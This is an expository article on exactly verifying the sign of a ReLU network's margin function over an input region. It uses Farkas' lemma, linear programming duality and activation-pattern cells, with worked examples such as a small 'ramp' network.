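# Exact characterisation of ReLU network decision boundaries with Farkas' lemma and linear programming

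## What does it mean to check a ReLU classifier's sign over a region?

A ReLU network is a neural network whose units apply the function ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. People use such networks to classify photographs, recommend turns to aircraft and control robots. Verifying a trained network means trying to prove that it behaves in a specified way on every input in some region, not only on the inputs someone has tested. Many of these proofs reduce to checking whether a single number computed by the network keeps its sign throughout the region. For ReLU networks, Farkas' lemma and linear programming, two tools from the theory of linear inequalities, are enough to determine this exactly, though sometimes only with a great deal of computation.

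### The network and its margin function

A feedforward network passes its input through a sequence of layers, in the standard definition that Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025), in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, set out. The input is a vector x, for instance the brightness of each pixel in an image. Put h₀ = x. Hidden layer l, for l = 1, …, m, then computes

zₗ = Wₗhₗ₋₁ + bₗ and hₗ = ReLU(zₗ),

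with ReLU acting on each entry separately. Each entry is one neuron. A neuron is on where its entry of zₗ is positive and off elsewhere. The matrices Wₗ and vectors bₗ (the weights and biases) come out of training, and verification treats them as constants. The final layer computes the outputs s(x) = Vhₘ + c and has no ReLU, as in Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, so the outputs can take either sign.

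Every step here except ReLU is affine, meaning a linear function plus a constant. Composing affine functions gives another affine function, so without the ReLUs the whole network would reduce to a single formula Wx + b and there would be little to verify. The definition also covers convolution, average pooling and the shortcut connections of residual networks, which are all linear operations (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017, *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*), as well as batch normalisation once training is over.

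A classifier for K classes has K outputs, one score per class, and assigns x to the class with the highest score. Suppose the right class is y. For any rival class i, the margin function is

f(x) = s_y(x) − s_i(x).

The function f is positive where class y scores higher than class i and negative where i scores higher. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where f is zero, which *The Geometric Structure of Fully-Connected ReLU Layers* (2023) calls the "zero-contour". With only two classes, a single function is enough to classify every input. In *Tight Certified Robustness via Min-Max Representations of ReLU Neural Networks*, Anderson, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2023) assign an input to the first class when the function is nonnegative and to the second when it is negative.

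With K classes, y has the top score throughout a region exactly when all K − 1 margin functions are nonnegative there. A classifier of the ten handwritten digits therefore requires nine sign checks per region. Computing the margins adds no difficulty, since s_y − s_i is an affine function of the last hidden layer, with weights equal to the difference of two rows of V. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) appends these differences to the network as one more affine layer, and *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) merges them into the existing last layer. Either way, f is a ReLU network with one output, so a method that can handle one scalar output can handle any number of classes.

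Wang and colleagues require f > 0 throughout the region, while Szász and colleagues require f ≥ 0. These conditions differ only when the minimum of f over the region is exactly zero, meaning the region touches the decision boundary without crossing it. Farkas' lemma is about nonnegative functions, so f ≥ 0 is the natural choice for what follows.

### The region, and the question

Verifying the classifier's sign over a convex set X of inputs means checking whether f(x) ≥ 0 for every x in X, or equivalently, whether the minimum of f over X is at least 0. A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Since f is continuous, it attains its minimum whenever X is closed and bounded. If the minimum is positive, it measures how far f stays above 0 on X. If it is negative, the point that attains it is the input in X where f falls furthest below 0.

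X is usually a polyhedron, a set described by finitely many linear inequalities Ax ≤ b. The most common one in the literature is a box around an image x₀ that the classifier gets right, where every pixel may change by at most ε. That gives two inequalities per pixel, or 1,568 for a digit image of 784 pixels, plus others that keep each brightness within its legal range. In an example from Anderson and colleagues, a car's camera image shows a pedestrian, and nobody should be able to make the classifier label the road as empty by altering the image imperceptibly.

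In control problems, X is often a set of physical states, such as positions and speeds. A controller reads a state and returns an action. A standard way to show that the controlled system settles down is to find a Lyapunov function V, an energy-like quantity that falls at every step. Checking that V falls is again a sign question, because V(x) minus V at the next state must be positive. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, pose this question on the box [−2, 2]² and observe that many control specifications also reduce to the sign of a scalar expression. If the controller, the model of the system and V are all ReLU networks, the whole expression is also a ReLU network.

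*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes a wider sample of examples from the yearly competition for verification software. One benchmark consists of 45 networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft, each with 300 neurons and only five inputs. The lowest output determines the advisory, so the subtraction in the margin function is reversed. Another benchmark covers nine control tasks with two to six state variables, and X is the entire bounded state space. A third classifies sentences, and X is the smallest box around the points that represent reworded versions of a sentence in a 30-dimensional space.

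That last construction shows how much depends on the choice of X. A proof covers only the points in the box, which may include points that correspond to no sentence and leave out a rewording that nobody thought of. Similarly, a slightly rotated image of a digit usually lies far outside a box of small brightness changes. Tjeng and colleagues acknowledge that finding a class of perturbations that matches what people see as similar remains a research problem. A verifier cannot solve this problem because it takes X as given.

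### Why passing every test proves nothing

The obvious way to check a sign is to try many points. A small network shows what can go wrong. On X = [−1, 1], let

g(x) = 1/8 − 1000·[ReLU(x − 0.3) − 2ReLU(x − 0.301) + ReLU(x − 0.302)].

The function g equals 1/8 outside the interval from 0.3 to 0.302 and dips to −7/8 inside it. The stretch where g is negative has length 0.00175, less than a thousandth of X, so a thousand random samples have about a 42 per cent chance of missing it. Following the slope downhill doesn't help either, because the slope is zero outside that interval. Checking a grid of points becomes impractical in higher dimensions. For a 784-pixel image, a grid with just two brightness values per pixel has 2⁷⁸⁴ points.

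Practitioners search for counterexamples with adversarial attacks, which work better than random sampling. The best-known attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts somewhere in X, moves repeatedly in the direction that lowers f, and steps back into X whenever it leaves. If an attack finds a point with f(x) < 0, that point is a counterexample and settles the question. If it finds none, we can conclude very little, because it may have missed one. Tjeng and colleagues could measure how often PGD misses counterexamples, because their exact method settled every image in the test set for some networks. For a digit classifier trained to withstand changes of up to 0.4 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1), PGD found errors for 39.22 per cent of the test images, but the true figure was 48.98 per cent. The attack therefore missed a counterexample for nearly one image in ten. For a network of the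 same design with changes of at most 0.1, the gap was much smaller, 4.11 against 4.38 per cent.

Those misses were accidental, but Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) produced similar ones deliberately in *SoundnessBench*. They trained 26 small networks, most of them with ReLU, to misclassify ten chosen points each while resisting attack everywhere else. They then ran PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, along with a second suite of attacks, and kept the 206 of 260 planted counterexamples that survived. In the two networks where they measured the distance, the hidden points lay on average within a few ten-thousandths of the decision boundary, so the pockets of misclassified inputs were thin. Ordinary training is not designed to hide errors, and the experiment does not show how common such pockets are in practice. But it shows that a strong attack can fail on a region known to contain a counterexample,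 which is why Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, do not let a failed attack rule out any part of the search.

### Proved, counterexample, unknown

A verifier can return one of three answers: "proved" (the property holds on all of X), "counterexample" (a point in X where it fails), or "unknown". A method is sound if it never returns "proved" for a false property. An exact method, which most of the literature calls complete, is sound and always returns one of the first two answers given enough time. An incomplete method is also sound, but it may return "unknown" however long it runs.

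The definition of exactness has to include soundness. Szász and colleagues define completeness separately, as the ability to confirm every true property. They note that under this definition, an attack that reports "true" whenever it finds no counterexample is complete, even though it also confirms many false properties.

Incomplete methods typically compute a lower bound on the minimum of f. If this bound is nonnegative, so is the minimum, and the property is proved. If the bound is −0.3, the minimum might be −0.3 or 0.1, so its sign remains unknown. These methods are attractive because they are fast. Exact methods lose some of their advantage under a time limit because, as Tjeng and colleagues note, they too leave some questions undecided, though a longer limit lets them decide more. The competition's scoring rules reflect how users rank these outcomes. A correct proof or counterexample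 earns 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150.

### A linear program, and an example to carry along

A linear program is the problem of minimising an affine function subject to finitely many linear inequalities. For example, the minimum of x + 1/8 subject to x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 1/2 is 1/8, at x = 0. A linear program can have many variables and inequalities, and it has three possible outcomes: no point satisfies all the inequalities, the function decreases without limit, or some point attains a minimum. Efficient algorithms can determine which case holds and find any minimum, even for very large programs. This is possible because linear programs are convex, so a point that no small step can improve is the best point overall. A ReLU network's margin function is in general not convex, so this guarantee does not hold over the whole of X.

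The following function, the ramp example, is about the smallest network on which the methods of verification behave differently:

f(x) = 1/8 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1/2), on X = [−1, 1].

The network has one input and one hidden layer of two neurons. The first neuron switches on at x = 0 and the second at x = 1/2, which cuts X into three parts.

| Part of X | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 1/2) | f(x) | Smallest value |
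|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 | off | off | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 0 ≤ x ≤ 1/2 | on | off | x + 1/8 | 1/8, at x = 0 |
| 1/2 ≤ x ≤ 1 | on | on | 5/8 | 5/8 |

The graph is flat, then rises, then is flat again. Its minimum is 1/8, so f is positive on all of X and the decision boundary lies outside X. The correct answer is therefore "proved". This is easy to see from the graph, but some fast incomplete methods return "unknown".

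The table is a small example of exact verification. Its middle row is the linear program described above, and the other two rows are linear programs with constant objectives. The same procedure applies to any ReLU network because the function f it computes is piecewise affine. Finitely many polyhedra cover the input space, and f agrees with a single affine function on each of them. *Deep ReLU Programming* (2020) reverses the connection by treating linear programming as the minimisation of a ReLU network over one of its affine regions. In principle, we can find the exact minimum of f over all of X by solving one linear program per piece and keeping the smallest result. But the number of pieces grows so quickly with the size of the network that, as Huchette and colleagues note, inspecting each one is prohibitive. On any single piece, linear programming fully answers the sign question, and Farkas'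 lemma provides multipliers that anyone can use to check the answer without repeating the search.

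## How does Farkas' lemma decide whether an affine function is nonnegative on a polyhedron?

Farkas' lemma characterises the linear inequalities that follow from a given list of linear inequalities. If every inequality in the list holds, then so does any weighted sum of them with nonnegative weights. By the lemma, if the list has at least one solution, every linear inequality that follows from it can be derived from such a weighted sum.

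On the middle piece of the ramp example, f(x) = x + 1/8, and the piece consists of the points with −x ≤ 0 and x ≤ 1/2. With weight 1 on −x ≤ 0 and weight 0 on x ≤ 1/2, we can write

f(x) = 1·x + 0·(1/2 − x) + 1/8.

Each term is nonnegative on the piece, so f is too.

Gyula Farkas (1847–1930), a Hungarian mathematician and physicist, came to linear inequalities through mechanics. Lagrange had worked out when a mechanical system is in equilibrium if its constraints are equations, as for a bead on a wire. Farkas wanted to do the same for inequality constraints, as for a block that can rise off a table but not sink into it. He published his theory in German in 1902, under the name Julius Farkas. Several closely related statements are now named after him. Border (2020) notes in *Inequalities and alternatives* that the 1902 theorem was a hybrid of the two best known, containing both equations and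 inequalities.

### The forms of the lemma

Let X = {x : Ax ≤ b} be a nonempty polyhedron and let ℓ(x) = cᵀx + d be an affine function. (An inequality between vectors means that it holds entry by entry.) In its affine form, Farkas' lemma is the statement that ℓ(x) ≥ 0 for every x in X exactly when some vector λ satisfies

λ ≥ 0, c + Aᵀλ = 0 and d − bᵀλ ≥ 0.

The vector λ has one entry, or multiplier, for each inequality in Ax ≤ b, and a λ that meets these conditions is a Farkas certificate. One line shows that a certificate is enough. If c + Aᵀλ = 0, then for every x

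cᵀx + d = λᵀ(b − Ax) + (d − bᵀλ),

and on X both terms on the right are nonnegative.

Multipliers can also prove that a polyhedron has no points. The set {x : Ax ≤ b} is empty exactly when some λ ≥ 0 has Aᵀλ = 0 and bᵀλ < 0. Again, one direction is immediate, because any point in the set would satisfy the weighted sum of the inequalities, 0 ≤ bᵀλ, which is false. For example, no point satisfies x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, −x₁ ≤ −1 and −x₂ ≤ −1/2 together, because adding the three gives 0 ≤ −1/2. Similarly, Border explains that a system of linear equations has no solution exactly when some weighted sum of the equations gives 0 = 1.

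Both statements follow from the classical form of the lemma, which concerns nonnegative solutions of equations. For any matrix M and vector g, exactly one of these holds:

- some y ≥ 0 satisfies My = g;
- some v satisfies Mᵀv ≥ 0 and gᵀv < 0.

The two alternatives cannot both hold, since My = g would give gᵀv = yᵀ(Mᵀv) ≥ 0. The vectors My with y ≥ 0 form a cone, which consists of all nonnegative combinations of the columns of M. Either g lies in this cone, or a plane through the origin separates g from it, and v is perpendicular to that plane. For example, if the columns are (2, 1) and (1, 3), the cone is a two-dimensional wedge, and g = (1, 0) lies below it. The vector v = (−1, 2) separates them, since its dot products with the columns are 0 and 5 and its dot product with g is −1.

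To get the infeasibility form, we turn Ax ≤ b into equations with nonnegative unknowns. The standard conversion, given in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' article *Motzkin transposition theorem*, writes x as a difference x⁺ − x⁻ of nonnegative vectors and adds a vector s ≥ 0 for the slack b − Ax. The equations then have matrix M = (A, −A, I) and right-hand side g = b. If they have no solution, the classical form gives a v with Aᵀv ≥ 0, −Aᵀv ≥ 0, v ≥ 0 and bᵀv < 0. The first two conditions imply Aᵀv = 0, so v is the λ we want.

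The affine form takes one more step, and this step also produces counterexamples. A certificate for ℓ is a nonnegative solution (λ, s) of the equations Aᵀλ = −c and bᵀλ + s = d. If there is none, the classical form supplies a vector u and a number t ≥ 0 with

Au + tb ≥ 0 and dt − cᵀu < 0.

If t > 0, the point x = −u/t satisfies Ax ≤ b, and ℓ(x) = (dt − cᵀu)/t is negative. If t = 0, we can start at any point of X and move in the direction −u forever without leaving X, while ℓ falls at a constant rate and eventually becomes negative. So if no multipliers exist, X contains a point where ℓ is negative. The lemma therefore decides whether ℓ is nonnegative on X, because there is always either a certificate (the multipliers) or a counterexample (such a point), and each is easy to check.

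### Why the multipliers exist

We still have to prove the classical form. Suppose g lies outside the cone C, let z be the point of C nearest to g, and put v = z − g. If m is a column of M, then z + tm stays in C for every t ≥ 0. If vᵀm were negative, a small step from z in the direction m would reach a point of C closer to g, which is impossible, so Mᵀv ≥ 0. Scaling z slightly up or down also keeps it in C and cannot bring it closer to g, so vᵀz = 0. Hence gᵀv = (z − v)ᵀv = −vᵀv, which is negative because g is not in C.

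Border's proof takes the same approach, using a general theorem on separating convex sets. The existence of a nearest point needs care because it requires the cone to be closed, meaning that it contains its boundary. A cone built from finitely many vectors is always closed, but one built from infinitely many may not be, which matters for regions with curved edges.

Another proof uses Fourier–Motzkin elimination instead of geometry. Elimination removes the variables from Ax ≤ b one at a time. Each inequality that involves x₁ gives either an upper or a lower bound on x₁ in terms of the other variables. A suitable x₁ exists exactly when every lower bound is at most every upper bound, and each of these conditions is a sum of two of the original inequalities with positive weights. Replacing the inequalities that involve x₁ with these conditions gives a system with one fewer variable that is solvable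 exactly when the original is. Once all variables are gone, only inequalities of the form 0 ≤ β remain. If the original system had no solution, one of these has β < 0, and tracing back the weights that produced it gives a λ ≥ 0 with Aᵀλ = 0 and bᵀλ = β. Nathanson (2022), in *Polytopes, polyhedra, and the Farkas lemma*, uses elimination to show that the cone C is itself a polyhedron. A vector g outside C must then violate one of the inequalities that describe C, and the coefficients of that inequality give v.

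Elimination is a poor algorithm because the number of inequalities can grow rapidly. If the variable being eliminated has p upper bounds and q lower bounds, and r inequalities do not involve it, one round leaves pq + r inequalities. Sixteen inequalities can become 64 after one round and 1,024 after two. Practical software uses linear programming, which finds the multipliers without generating all the intermediate inequalities.

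Farkas' lemma is firmly established. Dvorak and Kolmogorov (2024), in *Duality theory in linear optimization and its extensions*, proved several versions of it in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

### The dual linear program

So far the lemma only decides whether ℓ ≥ 0. We can ask for more: what is the largest number γ for which multipliers prove ℓ ≥ γ on X? Applying the lemma to ℓ − γ, the condition becomes d − bᵀλ ≥ γ, so the best provable bound is the value of this problem:

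maximise d − bᵀλ subject to Aᵀλ = −c and λ ≥ 0.

This is another linear program, with the multipliers as its variables. It is the dual of the original, or primal, program, which minimises cᵀx + d subject to Ax ≤ b. Every λ that satisfies the dual constraints gives a lower bound on ℓ over X, which is called weak duality. Strong duality states that the best of these bounds equals the minimum. To prove it, let p be the minimum of ℓ on X. Since ℓ − p is nonnegative on X, Farkas' lemma gives a λ that satisfies the dual constraints with d − bᵀλ ≥ p, and by weak duality this bound cannot exceed p. Strong duality also implies Farkas' lemma, and *The discrete yet ubiquitous theorems of Carathéodory, Helly, Sperner, Tucker, and Tverberg* (2017) treats the two as equivalent.

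Optimal solutions x\* and λ\* of the two programs show whether ℓ is nonnegative on X. If the common optimal value p is nonnegative, so is ℓ on X, and λ\* is a Farkas certificate. If p is negative, x\* is a counterexample, and λ\* proves that ℓ is no smaller anywhere else on X. If ℓ is unbounded below on X, no λ satisfies the dual constraints.

At the optimal solutions x\* and λ\*, cᵀx\* + d equals d − bᵀλ\*, so the term λ\*ᵀ(b − Ax\*) in the identity above must be zero. An inequality can therefore have a positive multiplier only if it holds with equality at x\*. The dual has one equation per input variable, so some optimal λ\* has at most that many positive entries. For the box around a 784-pixel image, which has 1,568 inequalities, 784 positive multipliers suffice.

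Multipliers can also be read as prices. Dvorak and Kolmogorov find that the cheapest lunch of rice and lentils with at least 30 grams of protein and 700 kilocalories is 332 grams of rice and 234 grams of lentils, for 0.714 euros. The multipliers are about 0.0142 euros per gram of protein and 0.00041 euros per kilocalorie. At these prices the required nutrients are worth 30 × 0.0142 + 700 × 0.00041, which is 0.714 euros up to rounding. Neither food sells for less than its nutrients are worth, so no lunch that meets the requirements can be cheaper. If there are no lentils, the best lunch is 1.11 kilograms of rice, for 1.02 euros. That much rice contains far more than 700 kilocalories, so the calorie requirement no longer binds and its price drops to zero.

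### A worked example in two dimensions

Let X be the set of points in the plane with

x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 4, 3x₁ + x₂ ≤ 6, −x₁ ≤ 0 and −x₂ ≤ 0.

It has four corners, at (0, 0), (2, 0), (8/5, 6/5) and (0, 2). Is ℓ(x) = 3 − x₁ − x₂ nonnegative on X? Here c = (−1, −1) and d = 3, so the multipliers must satisfy

λ₁ + 3λ₂ − λ₃ = 1 and 2λ₁ + λ₂ − λ₄ = 1,

and they prove the lower bound 3 − 4λ₁ − 6λ₂. Many choices are possible, and some are better than others.

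| Multipliers (λ₁, λ₂, λ₃, λ₄) | Lower bound on ℓ | Does it prove ℓ ≥ 0? |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 1) | −1 | no |
| (1/2, 1/6, 0, 1/6) | 0 | yes |
| (2/5, 1/5, 0, 0) | 1/5 | yes |

The multipliers in the last row correspond to the identity

3 − x₁ − x₂ = (2/5)(4 − x₁ − 2x₂) + (1/5)(6 − 3x₁ − x₂) + 1/5.

No multipliers can give a bound above 1/5, because ℓ equals 1/5 at the corner (8/5, 6/5). The middle row shows that any multipliers with a nonnegative bound prove that ℓ is nonnegative, even if the bound isn't optimal. The top row shows that stopping the search early can leave a true property unproved if the multipliers are poorly chosen.

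With the constant d lowered to 5/2, the function ℓ(x) = 5/2 − x₁ − x₂ takes negative values on X. The constraints on λ do not involve d, so the multipliers (2/5, 1/5, 0, 0) are still the best. They give the bound 5/2 − 14/5 = −3/10, which is negative, so no certificate exists. The primal solution is again (8/5, 6/5), and it is a counterexample because ℓ = −3/10 there.

### Empty regions, strict inequalities and rational numbers

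The affine form assumes that X has at least one point. If X is empty, every function is trivially nonnegative on it, but multipliers may not exist. For example, the conditions x₁ ≤ 0 and −x₁ ≤ −1 in the plane contradict each other, and no weighted sum of them contains x₂, so ℓ(x) = x₂ has no certificate. Adding the two conditions with weight 1 each gives 0 ≤ −1, which proves instead that no point satisfies both. A verifier needs such proofs of emptiness because many combinations of on and off neurons do not occur for any input in X.

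If the description of X includes an upper and a lower bound on every coordinate, the affine form is valid whether or not X is empty. The bounds alone let us solve Aᵀλ = −c for any c. If X is empty, we can then add a large multiple of an emptiness certificate to λ, which leaves Aᵀλ unchanged and makes d − bᵀλ as large as we like.

Some specifications require ℓ > 0 rather than ℓ ≥ 0. A counterexample is then a point with Ax ≤ b and ℓ(x) ≤ 0. These inequalities are all non-strict, so the infeasibility form of Farkas' lemma applies directly. For nonempty X, the only change is that the certificate must satisfy d − bᵀλ > 0.

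Strict inequalities in the description of the region need a stronger theorem. The function ℓ(x) = x is positive on the set 0 < x ≤ 1, but its minimum over the closed interval [0, 1] is zero, so the dual program cannot prove that it is positive. Theodore Motzkin's transposition theorem, from his thesis of the 1930s, covers this case. In the version that the Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives, the system Ax ≤ b, Bx < e has no solution exactly when some y ≥ 0 and z ≥ 0 satisfy Aᵀy + Bᵀz = 0 together with one of these conditions:

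- bᵀy + eᵀz < 0;
- bᵀy + eᵀz = 0 and z ≠ 0.

The weighted sum is either "0 is at most a negative number" or "0 < 0". In the example, a counterexample would satisfy −x < 0 and x ≤ 0, and adding these gives 0 < 0.

Linear programming software accepts only non-strict inequalities, so people often replace a strict one by adding a small margin ε. This is safe when the inequality is the property to be proved, since ℓ ≥ ε implies ℓ > 0, although the proof fails if the minimum of ℓ lies between 0 and ε. It is not safe when the inequality defines the region, because replacing x > 0 with x ≥ ε leaves the inputs between 0 and ε unchecked. Proving ℓ ≥ 0 requires no margin. Since ℓ is continuous, it is nonnegative on a nonempty region defined by strict inequalities exactly when it is nonnegative on the region obtained by making those inequalities non-strict.

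If all the entries of A, b, c and d are rational, then a certificate with rational multipliers exists whenever any certificate does. This follows from Fourier–Motzkin elimination, which only adds, multiplies, divides and compares, so it keeps rational numbers rational. Dvorak and Kolmogorov's computer-checked proof holds over any linearly ordered field, including the rationals. Border also records a version of Motzkin's theorem in which rational data give whole-number multipliers. A trained network's weights are rational, because computers store them as fractions whose denominators are powers of two. An exact certificate is therefore always available in principle, even though most solvers search for it with rounded numbers.

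### Balls and other convex regions

Not every input region is a polyhedron. A common alternative is the ball of all points within distance ε of x₀, where distance may mean any norm ‖·‖. For an affine function on a ball there is a closed formula:

minimum of ℓ over the ball = ℓ(x₀) − ε‖c‖\*,

where ‖c‖\*, the dual norm of c, is the largest value of cᵀu over vectors u with ‖u‖ ≤ 1. To see why, write each point of the ball as x₀ + εu. The function changes by εcᵀu, and the most negative value of this is −ε‖c‖\*.

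So ℓ is nonnegative on the ball exactly when ε is at most ℓ(x₀)/‖c‖\*, which is the distance from x₀ to the boundary ℓ = 0. Optimization Lab's *Duality* covers the general problem of minimising a norm subject to linear equations, and the dual of that problem gives the same distance. If c = (3, −4) and ℓ(x₀) = 1, the distance depends on the norm as follows.

| Norm that defines the ball | Shape in the plane | ‖c‖\* | Largest safe ε |
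|---|---|---|---|
| Largest absolute entry | square | 3 + 4 = 7 | 1/7 |
| Euclidean length | disc | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 1/5 |
| Sum of absolute entries | diamond | max(3, 4) = 4 | 1/4 |

The square is a polyhedron, so Farkas' lemma must agree with the formula there. The certificate confirms this by putting weight |cᵢ| on the lower bound for xᵢ if cᵢ is positive and on the upper bound if cᵢ is negative. On the disc, which is not a polyhedron, rational data no longer guarantee a rational minimum, because the minimum depends on the Euclidean length of c, which is √2 for c = (1, 1).

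The formula covers a whole ball but not a ball from which linear inequalities have cut a piece, and a verifier often needs the minimum of ℓ on such a piece. For these regions we need the convex version of the lemma. Yang, Xia and Wang (2021), in *Unifying Farkas lemma and S-lemma*, state it for convex functions f, g₁, …, gₘ on a convex set Ω. Under one extra condition, f is nonnegative at every point of Ω with all gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 exactly when some λ ≥ 0 satisfies

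f(x) + λ₁g₁(x) + … + λₘgₘ(x) ≥ 0 for every x in Ω.

The function f may be affine or, for example, the maximum of several affine functions. The extra condition, due to Morton Slater, is that some point x in the relative interior of Ω satisfies gᵢ(x) < 0 for all i. The relative interior of a set is the set without its edges, so if Ω is the whole space, x can be any point.

For a disc of radius ε around the origin, we can take g(x) = xᵀx − ε². The smallest value of cᵀx + d + λg(x) over all x is then d − cᵀc/(4λ) − λε². This is largest at λ = ‖c‖/(2ε), where it equals d − ε‖c‖, which matches the dual-norm formula.

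In the proof in Iancu (2025), *Convex Duality and Optimality Conditions*, the combinations of constraint and objective values that some point achieves, together with all worse combinations, form a convex set. A plane separates this set from the objective values below the minimum. The plane's slopes are the multipliers, unless it is vertical, in which case it puts no weight on the objective and gives no bound. Slater's condition rules out a vertical plane by requiring a strictly feasible point. Affine constraints do not have to hold strictly, a refinement that Boyd and Vandenberghe call the "sharpened" Slater condition in *Convex Optimization*, so the lemma for polyhedra needs no strictly feasible point.

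A disc that touches a half-plane shows what can go wrong without the condition. Let the region be the points with x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1 and x₁ ≥ 1. Only (1, 0) satisfies both, so no point lies strictly inside the disc and also in the half-plane. The function ℓ(x) = x₂ is zero at (1, 0) and therefore nonnegative on the region. A certificate would consist of λ, μ ≥ 0 with

x₂ + λ(x₁² + x₂² − 1) + μ(1 − x₁) ≥ 0 for all x₁ and x₂.

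On the line x₁ = 1 the left side is x₂ + λx₂², which is negative for small negative x₂ whatever λ is, so this true property has no certificate. With μ = 2λ, however, the left side is never below −1/(4λ), and we can bring this bound as close to zero as we like by increasing λ. The function x₂ + 1/8 stays away from zero on the region, and it has a certificate with λ = 2 and μ = 4.

Sometimes even large multipliers give a bound far from the true minimum. Iancu gives the example of minimising e^(−x) subject to x²/y ≤ 0 and y ≥ 1. The constraint forces x = 0, so the minimum is 1. But for any multiplier λ, the sum e^(−x) + λx²/y is almost zero when x is large and y = x³, so the best bound from the dual is 0. The gap arises because a set is not closed, which is the case the separation proof had to exclude. *Around a Farkas type Lemma* (Dinh, Goberna and Volle, 2023) proves that in general a convex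 version of the lemma holds only after one adds the missing boundary points to a certain cone. Exact multipliers exist if the corresponding set is already closed.

The lack of Slater's condition matters little for verification. Iancu also quotes a theorem which implies that, on a closed and bounded region, the dual bounds come arbitrarily close to the minimum even without the condition. So if ℓ has a positive minimum on a bounded piece of a ball, some multipliers certify this, and a nonnegative ℓ can lack a certificate only when its minimum is exactly zero.

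Convexity of the function is harder to do without. There are exceptions, such as the S-lemma, which Yang and colleagues also discuss. It gives a certificate of the same kind for one quadratic function subject to one quadratic constraint, convex or not, provided some point satisfies the constraint strictly. ReLU networks are not among the exceptions. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals 1 − |x|, is nonnegative on [−1, 1]. A certificate would need weights λ₁ and λ₂ on x ≤ 1 and −x ≤ 1 with

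1 − |x| + λ₁(x − 1) + λ₂(−x − 1) ≥ 0 for every x.

For large positive x this requires λ₁ − λ₂ ≥ 1, and for large negative x it requires λ₁ − λ₂ ≤ −1, so no weights satisfy both. If we split the interval at zero, f is affine on each half and weight 1 on a single inequality is enough, since f(x) = 1·(1 − x) on [0, 1] and f(x) = 1·(x + 1) on [−1, 0].

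## How do the affine pieces of a network give its exact decision boundary?

The function 1 − |x| needed separate multipliers for each half of [−1, 1], and every ReLU network splits into affine pieces in the same way. Once we fix which hidden neurons are on and which are off, each ReLU either passes its input through or outputs zero, so the network is an affine function on a polyhedron. Applying Farkas' lemma to every combination of on and off neurons gives an exact test for the whole region, and the decision boundary consists of the points in each polyhedron where its affine function is zero.

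### From an activation pattern to a cell

An activation pattern is a list that marks each hidden neuron as on or off. For a given pattern, let Dₗ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron of layer l that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. An input with this pattern has hₗ = Dₗzₗ in every layer. Substituting this into the definition of the network, one layer at a time, gives an affine formula for the inputs of all neurons:

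zₗ = Pₗx + qₗ, where P₁ = W₁, q₁ = b₁, Pₗ₊₁ = Wₗ₊₁DₗPₗ and qₗ₊₁ = Wₗ₊₁Dₗqₗ + bₗ₊₁.

If the margin function is f = rᵀhₘ + r₀, then f(x) = cᵀx + d with c = PₘᵀDₘr and d = rᵀDₘqₘ + r₀.

The cell of the pattern is the set of inputs for which these formulas agree with the pattern. It has one inequality per hidden neuron:

- (Pₗx + qₗ)ᵢ ≥ 0 if neuron i of layer l is on;
- (Pₗx + qₗ)ᵢ ≤ 0 if it is off.

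The formulas hold at every point of the cell. The first-layer inequalities guarantee that h₁ = D₁z₁, which makes the formula for z₂ correct. The second-layer inequalities then guarantee that h₂ = D₂z₂, and so on up to the output. Croce and colleagues point out that one can find the cell containing a particular input by running the network on that input once and reading off the pattern.

A neuron whose input is exactly zero satisfies both inequalities, so neighbouring cells share a wall. This overlap doesn't change the network's output, because ReLU(0) = 0 under either formula, and it keeps every cell closed, as linear programming requires. *Just-in-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-Type Networks* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same convention in a method that divides the input space only where needed to answer a given question.

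### An exact test, pattern by pattern

Let X = {x : Ax ≤ b} be the input region. For a given pattern, write the cell as Gx ≤ k and the margin function on it as cᵀx + d. (G, k, c and d all depend on the pattern.) Then f(x) ≥ 0 for every x in X exactly when, for each activation pattern, some λ ≥ 0 and μ ≥ 0 form one of these certificates:

- **infeasibility:** Aᵀλ + Gᵀμ = 0 and bᵀλ + kᵀμ < 0;
- **nonnegativity:** c + Aᵀλ + Gᵀμ = 0 and d − bᵀλ − kᵀμ ≥ 0.

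To prove this, suppose first that every pattern has a certificate, and take any x in X. Since x lies in the cell of its own pattern, that pattern cannot have an infeasibility certificate. It must have a nonnegativity certificate, so f(x) ≥ 0. Conversely, suppose that f is nonnegative on X. If the cell of a pattern contains no point of X, Farkas' lemma gives an infeasibility certificate. If the cell contains a point of X, then cᵀx + d is nonnegative on the nonempty polyhedron where the cell and X overlap, so the lemma gives a nonnegativity certificate.

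In practice, a verifier solves one linear program per pattern, minimising cᵀx + d over the part of the cell inside X. The solver returns either the multipliers for one of the two certificates or a point where f is negative. If it returns such a point, the verifier can stop.

The ramp example has two hidden neurons, with inputs x and x − 1/2, so it has four patterns. The multipliers in the table apply to the two cell inequalities in the order shown. The multipliers for the bounds −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 are all zero.

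| Neurons | Cell inequalities | f on the cell | Multipliers | What they prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off, off | x ≤ 0, x ≤ 1/2 | 1/8 | (0, 0) | f ≥ 1/8 |
| on, off | −x ≤ 0, x ≤ 1/2 | x + 1/8 | (1, 0) | f ≥ 1/8 |
| on, on | −x ≤ 0, −x ≤ −1/2 | 5/8 | (0, 0) | f ≥ 5/8 |
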